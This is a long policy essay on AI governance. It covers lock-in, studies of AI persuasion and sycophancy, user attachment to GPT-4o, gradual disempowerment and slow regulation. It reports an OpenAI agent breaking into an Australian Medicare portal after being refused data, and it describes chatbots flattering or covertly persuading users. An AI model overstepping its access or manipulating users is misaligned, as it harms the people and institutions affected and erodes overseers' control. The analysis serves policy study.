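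Americans also disagree about how to respond to job loss, their most common fear about AI, which worried 64% of them. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, describes a survey on 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund, that included arguments for and against. CSAIP concluded that there was no consensus on which policies the country needs. It also warned that some policies large enough for the problem would struggle to win public support.

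People might still accept a decision they disliked if they trusted whoever made it. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and 20% trusted the federal government. Even for independent experts, the figure was just 43%.

### The case against settling values early

Some philosophers think society should wait to settle the largest questions about the future, even if it could settle them soon. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself and then spend a long time considering what kind of future it wants. He calls this period the long reflection, an idea he developed with the philosopher William MacAskill. Ord would let people act before they have finished thinking, but he wants them to be confident enough about the general direction before they take any step that could be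 irreversible.

Past moral errors are a strong reason for this caution. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks what would have happened if the values common in Western Europe 250 years ago had become permanent. Slavery would still be considered acceptable, and women would still be second-class citizens. Wide agreement at the time would not have prevented this, because the people allowed to take part held these views. Some views that nearly everyone holds today may be just as wrong, and nobody can reliably tell which.

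In the past, no political settlement was permanent. Rulers died, their successors reinterpreted the rules, soldiers refused orders and foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. An institution could store AI systems that understood its founders' values in detail, and use error correction to keep the data intact. If a rule was unclear in a new situation, the institution could ask one of these systems what the founders would have wanted. It could also test new AI systems against the originals to check that their goals had not drifted.

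Copies in many places would protect the institution from accidents, and AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers without ever rebelling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this would be technically feasible. It would require AI that reliably follows the chosen values, and nearly all the world's powers would have to join the institution or submit to it.

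If they are right, early agreement on values could be more dangerous than continued disagreement, because people might use AI to make that agreement permanent. They might do so with good intentions, to protect a hard-won consensus from later generations who seemed likely to abandon it.

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a bad idea, arguing that the world would need a powerful government to prevent irreversible changes for so long, and that this government might never give up its power. MacAskill recognizes a similar paradox in which keeping the future open may require protecting some institutions and ideas, such as free debate, from change.

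### Why provisional rules are still needed

People still have to live with AI while they postpone decisions about values. If a legislature cannot decide whether a chatbot may act as a teenager's romantic partner, the company that runs the chatbot decides. Millions of teenagers may then grow up with a choice that the public never voted on. If AI greatly speeds up research, people may be unable to postpone larger decisions either, and Forethought argues that they cannot always leave these decisions to more advanced AI later.

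A provisional rule avoids much of the danger of lock-in. A legislature could ban romantic chatbots for people under 16, and the ban would lapse after five years unless legislators renewed it. By then they could compare teenagers in countries with and without such a ban. Supporters would not need to agree about love or childhood, and opponents would know when they could reopen the question.

A rule can be hard to change even when the formal process is easy, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. A government that allowed chatbot partners for five years and then tried to ban them could face much stronger protests than if it had banned them at the start. If two policies are both plausible, it is therefore safer to begin with the one that would be easier to abandon.

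Ball gives a reason to settle some questions early. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers or police, which has given ordinary people strong bargaining power. If AI could do all this work, people might lose that power even if elections continued. A public that spent decades reflecting on its values might then have no way to put its conclusions into effect.

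This argument applies mainly to rules about power, such as who may command AI systems that replace soldiers and how citizens can remove those in charge. These rules would also help keep other questions open. People don't have to decide now what they owe to an AI with interests of its own, or how to live if machines do most of the work, but they need to make sure they can still decide later.

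## How AI changes the values people are trying to settle

Altman expected society and AI to co-evolve, with each influencing the other. As people work out what they want from AI, they also ask it for advice, confide in it and arrange their work around it, which can change what they want. A chatbot may argue for a view, flatter its users, become a companion, give millions of people the same advice or become hard to do without. People are supposed to change their minds as they gain experience, but if AI helps form the opinions by which society later judges AI, public agreement is weaker evidence of what people want than it appears to be.

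### Persuasion

Chatbots instructed to persuade can change people's political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed about two-fifths of the original effect.

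The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than a point. But some models became less accurate as they produced more claims. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

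A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

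In all these experiments, however, the researchers paid people to discuss politics with a persuasive partner. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Four in ten of these participants never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics.

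The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Participants in the hidden campaign were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted to secretly change its users' politics would therefore have trouble doing so just by changing a chatbot's instructions, though it might do better by training the model to persuade.

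People bring personal and moral questions to chatbots, which gives chatbots more chances to influence them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued that the acts they had rated mildly were worse than they thought and that the acts they had rated harshly were less bad. The mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, the harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes lasted two weeks.

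These results need testing in a larger trial. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Ratings of the comparison scenarios started near the middle on average, so they would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

### Flattery and attachment

Flattery can change people's judgment even if nobody intends to persuade them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

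The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on user ratings can therefore reward flattery, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

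Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Some users let Claude decide what was right or wrong, for instance by asking it whether they were good people. Severe cases of this occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, and users rated risky conversations higher than average. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgment that was not really their own, though they relied on signs such as regret, which people whose values had changed might not feel.

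Some users become attached to a particular model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The next day, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By August 12, all paying users had it back by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Willison. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work.

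Lai analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Users also objected to having no choice, and the posts that described this most forcefully were more likely to mention rights. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covered about 57,000 posts and found that people discussed OpenAI's response and whether they could trust the company about as often as their experiences with the model.

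OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice and another protest. The company said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The public that formed around GPT-4o had delayed its removal by six months but could not prevent it.

The people who wanted to keep GPT-4o were few, but they cared a great deal. The posts Lai analyzed came from 381 accounts. Users who might have been better off with a less agreeable model had little reason to campaign for GPT-4o's removal, and many would not have known that it was affecting them. A regulator trying to withdraw a popular but harmful system would face the same imbalance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because it leads them to oppose the model's removal.

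Dependence can have the same effect even without affection. One user in Lai's study had built a creative business around GPT-4o and described its disappearance as a serious blow. Someone in that position judges a proposed rule partly by how much it would cost to rebuild the business. In a trade that has used AI for ten years, younger workers may never have learned to do the job without it, so a rule that their older colleagues would once have welcomed may seem absurd to them.

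### The same advice for everyone

If millions of people consult the same few AI models, their views may grow more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this could make a whole population confident of something false. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, the users make their own imperfect observations and combine them with the AI's estimate, which draws on what the users already believe. They treat this estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier beliefs twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

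Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. One trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies their confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the echo grows exponentially, while new observations add to confidence only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the first few rounds then dominate, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Otherwise it finds the right one. With 100 users, the group goes wrong if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

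This threshold is harder to cross if the AI does not treat every additional user as additional evidence. If it gives all its users together the weight of one person, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so the threshold is crossed only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of people would also counteract the loop.

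They also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations from a site that offered access to ChatGPT's models, measuring how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Over a year, this variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. This is weak evidence, since something else could have changed around those three dates. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, also argues that the process reinforces itself, because less varied training data leads to less varied answers, which then shape what users expect.

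Even if questions about values have no correct answer for a population to drift away from, the loop would still be a problem for Altman's argument, because the agreement it produced would look like success. Suppose a poll found that 80% of a country agreed on what AI may do. If most of them had formed this view with the help of the same model, they might only be repeating an opinion that was slightly more common when the model was trained. The poll results would look the same if people had reached agreement by comparing their experiences. If a government then made the agreement permanent, it would lock in an opinion that had spread by accident.

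### When changed values count as learning

New technology has often changed moral views, and not always for the worse. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls this technomoral change. The contraceptive pill, a standard example, separated sex from the risk of pregnancy and so weakened one of the main practical reasons for condemning sex outside marriage. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, drawing on the pragmatist John Dewey, describe values as tools that people bring from earlier situations and revise when the tools no longer help with a new problem. On this view, a society should not judge AI only by the values it held before AI arrived. But it can't rely only on its later values either, because AI will have helped to form them.

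In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which are desires that adjust to what is available without the person choosing or noticing the change. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster suggested that such a preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available again, whereas a preference learned from experience of both options usually lasts.

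For example, a care home replaces its evening visitors with a chatbot. One resident misses the visitors at first, but a year later he says he never cared much for company. If the visits resumed and he soon looked forward to them again, he had only adapted to going without them. By contrast, a patient who has always left decisions to her doctor starts asking a chatbot to explain her test results. She learns that she wants to understand her treatment, and she keeps asking her doctor for reasons even when she has no chatbot to help.

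Elster's test does not detect every distortion. After August 12, subscribers could choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and some still chose GPT-4o, so they were not just resigned to it. But flattery can distort a preference even when people have other options. A better test in such cases is whether people would keep the preference if they knew how it had formed. Someone who learned that training had rewarded a model for agreeing with its users might still enjoy its warmth but stop trusting its opinion of a family quarrel.

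Sharma and colleagues use a related standard, counting a value judgment as distorted if it doesn't fit the person's deeper principles. Their example is someone who values a forest but, under subtle pressure from an AI, comes to believe that economic needs should override the forest's protection. If AI gradually changed the deeper principles too, the new judgment would fit them and wouldn't count as distorted. Society would then need an outside comparison, such as records of earlier opinions or communities that use AI much less.

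### Losing influence without a sudden event

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control over their future even if AI improved slowly and never rebelled. They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. If AI could replace that work and thought, there would be less pressure on these systems to serve people.

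In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so others follow. As wages disappear, more of the economy may serve whoever owns or directs the machines, even if output grows rapidly.

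Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas needed human followers, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without this limit.

Governments would also no longer need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Ball sees that need as a source of ordinary people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relied on AI to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians and policed protests.

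Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, which would restore people's power as consumers. But citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

A slow transition would not remove the incentives behind this. At each step, a company or ministry that hands one more task to AI gains an advantage over one that refuses. The early steps may also look like successes, because prices fall and services improve. Popper's argument for small steps relies on people being able to correct them, but these steps would gradually weaken the means of correction, such as votes, strikes and consumer choice. The whole series could become very high-stakes even if each step was low-stakes.

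### Whether people could stop it

This argument depends on AI becoming able to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People would keep much of their influence if progress stopped while employers and governments still needed many of them, or if customers insisted on human nurses, teachers and judges and could pay for them. But AI could do damage without replacing everyone, because a government that needed half as many workers and soldiers could more easily ignore its citizens.

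People might also notice what was happening and vote to stop it, and most Americans already want their government involved in regulating AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, partly because doctors could count the deaths. Nobody keeps a similar count of how much influence people are losing, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, for example, what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. Voters could demand such figures now, while governments still need their support.

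AI could mislead people, but it could also help them reason. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow. But AI can quickly produce a lot of relevant information for a false argument as well as a true one, so its effect depends heavily on who instructs it. Outsiders can check a chatbot's influence to some extent, because it can persuade people only through what it tells them. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that compare a chatbot's answers over time.

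Ownership and law might protect people who no longer had wages. These people could hold shares in AI companies or receive payments from a national fund, and courts could enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that property would be enough, noting that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out far richer. But this took generations, and many aristocrats stayed wealthy, which suggests that owners can live comfortably long after they lose control of where their society is going.

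Laws also need a government willing to enforce them. Norway has remained a democracy despite great oil wealth, probably in part because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. That is a good reason to build such institutions for AI early. But Norway's government still depends on its citizens, so its experience can't show how long those institutions would last under a government that didn't.

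## How long it takes to turn agreement into rules

Even after people agree on what they want from AI, turning that agreement into law takes time, and AI keeps spreading in the meantime. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

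Releasing AI early is meant to avoid this problem by letting people learn about the harms while they can still act on them, but it also makes people dependent on the AI. GPT-4o had been out for only about 15 months when thousands of users protested against its removal.

### What makes a technology hard to change

American companies began adding a lead compound to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then built more powerful engines that needed this fuel, and oil companies built refineries that relied on the additive to make the fuel cheaply. By the 1970s, removing lead meant redesigning engines, refitting refineries and continuing to sell leaded fuel for older cars.

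AI is becoming entrenched faster, partly because of the money invested in it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are counting on future products, so they lose money if a rule forbids one of those products, even before it is built. Employers also entrench AI when they reorganize work around it and let go of the staff who could do the work without it.

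Governments also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rivalry with other countries can also delay rules. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. He said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). In June he signed a version that made the reviews voluntary.

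AI is easier to change than gasoline in one respect, because a company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, while a car stays on the road for 15 years. Whether people write good rules while they can still enforce them depends on how quickly their institutions work.

### How long earlier warnings took

The European Environment Agency collected cases of slow regulation, including that of asbestos, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first regulated the dust 33 years later, in 1931, but only in factories that made asbestos products, so builders who cut the material had no protection. The European Union decided on a full ban in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

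Leaded gasoline took almost as long to regulate. In 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and a year later the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that car exhaust would slowly poison the public. The US government set its first general limits on lead in gasoline in 1973, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. For about four decades, industry-paid scientists did most of the research on the additive. AI companies have a similar advantage today, because they know much more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

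The delay has been shorter for social media and children. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006. In 2017 Britain's Royal Society for Public Health warned that Instagram and Snapchat were bad for young people's mental health, although researchers still disagree about how large the effect is. In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced it. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to enforce that minimum. Most of the eight years between the British warning and enforcement passed before enough politicians wanted to act.

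Governments moved fairly quickly on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. The treaty let governments tighten the limits as evidence came in. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell.

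The European Environment Agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings were right, so the delays in those cases may not be typical. Regulators who act on every early warning will sometimes restrict something harmless. The 2013 volume reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and classified only four as actual false alarms, which suggests that such mistakes are less common than critics of regulation claim.

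### The first AI laws

Legislators have moved faster on AI than they did on asbestos. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added that chapter during negotiations, according to the Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU published the law in July 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until August 2, 2026.

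The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as grading exams or screening job applicants, will take longer. They require companies to manage risks and let people oversee the system. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes that postponed the duties. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), on the site Auton AI News, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for most of these uses and August 2028 for the rest. The rules for exam-grading AI will apply about six years after the Commission proposed them.

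Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time by postponing its demands on high-risk systems. Raposo considers the demands excessive and thinks the EU should have changed them instead. Someone who considers them reasonable could also regret the delay, since companies will have another 16 months to build products and habits that the law will then disrupt.

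California was faster, but it needed two attempts. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. Newsom signed it one year after the veto. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

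| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

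Counting from SB 1047, California's total is almost two years. The state laws also cover much less than the European one. They mostly require companies to write down and disclose what they do, which is easier to agree on than what AI may do in schools or hiring.

Even two years is long compared with the pace of new models. Claude Fable 5 reached the public fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, whereas New York's law takes effect a year after the governor signed it. A law can also be out of date when it takes effect. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly as one where someone is injured or killed, or where a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Less than six months after the law took effect, an OpenAI agent broke into a foreign government's website without hurting anyone, which probably falls outside this definition.

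### Whether incidents speed things up

Lawsuits can bring change before any new law exists, because courts apply existing rules on negligence and defective products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. A year later the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days later.

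California addressed the same concern in a law, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. The law took effect in January 2026, about 14 months after Garcia sued. Experience with a released product led to a rule fairly quickly, which fits Altman's argument, but only after children had died. Lawsuits also only work when an injured person can identify the company responsible, and they can end without settling the legal question. Character.AI and Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

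Governments may react faster when they are the victims. At about 4 a.m. on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages the government later gave to parliament.

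OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency's address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and nine more inside the government. A duty to report incidents quickly could have saved most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the delay before the breach was documented.

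Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the government's response on November 10, two months after the email. A new regulator would enforce safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and rapidly report incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one was to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

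None of this was yet a rule. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had already given that year for new AI laws, so the breach seems to have made the planned law stricter without bringing it forward.

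The Medicare case is still one of the best examples of a government learning from a minor mistake. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, but it led him to prepare rules because he thought a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. However, this lesson depended on OpenAI finding the breach and choosing to report it. Gradual release played no part, because the agent was not a released product.

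### The White House Accord

The United States responded to the incidents of 2026 with a promise. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

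1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

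The accord covers internal models as well as public ones, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were running inside OpenAI. But it creates no legal requirements, and it would give nobody the power to punish a company that ignored its auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

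A voluntary agreement could be a useful trial for a law. Companies would find out which audits work, and legislators could then make those audits compulsory. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Past experience is discouraging, though. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised President Biden that outside experts would test their models before release. That October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. By September 2026 the companies were again making voluntary promises about outside checks.

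### Efforts to stop or replace state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the binding American rules come from the states. Some politicians and companies want to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to the policy database AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the document in July 2026.

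There is a reasonable case for a single national law. A small company may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, and a model trained in one state is available in all of them. But if Congress overrides the state laws before agreeing on a national one, the country has to start the process again, and the states can no longer try out different rules.

Companies and investors have also put a lot of money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a light national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

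Most Americans want the government involved in regulating AI, but few will choose a candidate on this issue alone. A company whose business depends on a single clause of a bill can focus on that clause alone. Legislators who saw what Bores faced may decide that sponsoring an AI bill is not worth it, even if their voters would like one.

### Preparing to act before deciding how

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. Some recent proposals apply similar reasoning to AI. A government can build the ability to make and enforce rules before it knows which ones it will need.

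In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should set up reporting requirements, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, build the capacity to test models before release and write voluntary standards for securing model weights. They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new law. They oppose leaving AI to the market, which they say handles risks to national security and democracy badly, and they also oppose heavy precautionary restrictions, which they say could drive developers to countries with less oversight. Putting these measures in place takes years, and they warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

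SB 53 shows why flexible definitions are useful. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers find a way to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models. A state department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An agency with the power to change the threshold on its own could extend the law to those models within weeks.

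Governments find it harder to hire skilled people than to gain legal powers. After Albanese's announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models. Governments compete for these people with companies that can pay far more. Winter and Bullock expect their plan to cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies. A negligible burden is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less so for compulsory testing, which could delay a product.

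The plan's main weakness is that a government with the power to act may not use it. Winter and Bullock want regulation to follow "when and if it becomes clear" that it is needed, but people will disagree about when that is. By then AI companies may have more users, more money and closer ties to the military, all of which make it harder for the government to act. One remedy is to agree on triggers in advance. A legislature could decide, for example, that outside audits become compulsory as soon as any company's agent breaks into a computer system without permission. Companies would then have to argue against a rule already in place. Flexible powers are also open to abuse, because they let officials loosen a definition as quickly as tighten it.

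The research organization RAND proposed a larger plan for the United States in 2026, called the Freedom of Action strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it. Jack Clark, who defended the staged release of GPT-2, is now at Anthropic. RAND starts from five things nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist in a stable way
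- whether countries can agree to restrain development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether a government could suppress other AI programs

The best policy depends on the answers. A verified worldwide halt may be best if danger is near and countries can cooperate, while the case for moving fast is stronger if danger is far off. RAND therefore recommends spending money now to keep as many of these policies available as possible. The United States would invest in safety research, track who has large amounts of computing power, develop technology to verify international agreements, train regulators, overhaul its security agencies and prepare emergency plans. Clark thinks the country is doing little of this, and compares it to someone who spends everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts or brakes.

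Keeping open one of the policies RAND considers can close off another. For example, the United States could try to lead in AI and suppress its rivals, or it could develop superintelligence jointly with China. Preparing for dominance would involve secrecy and measures against Chinese AI, which would give China little reason to trust an offer of joint development. Tools for verifying agreements are a better investment because they would help with a joint project, a slowdown or a halt.

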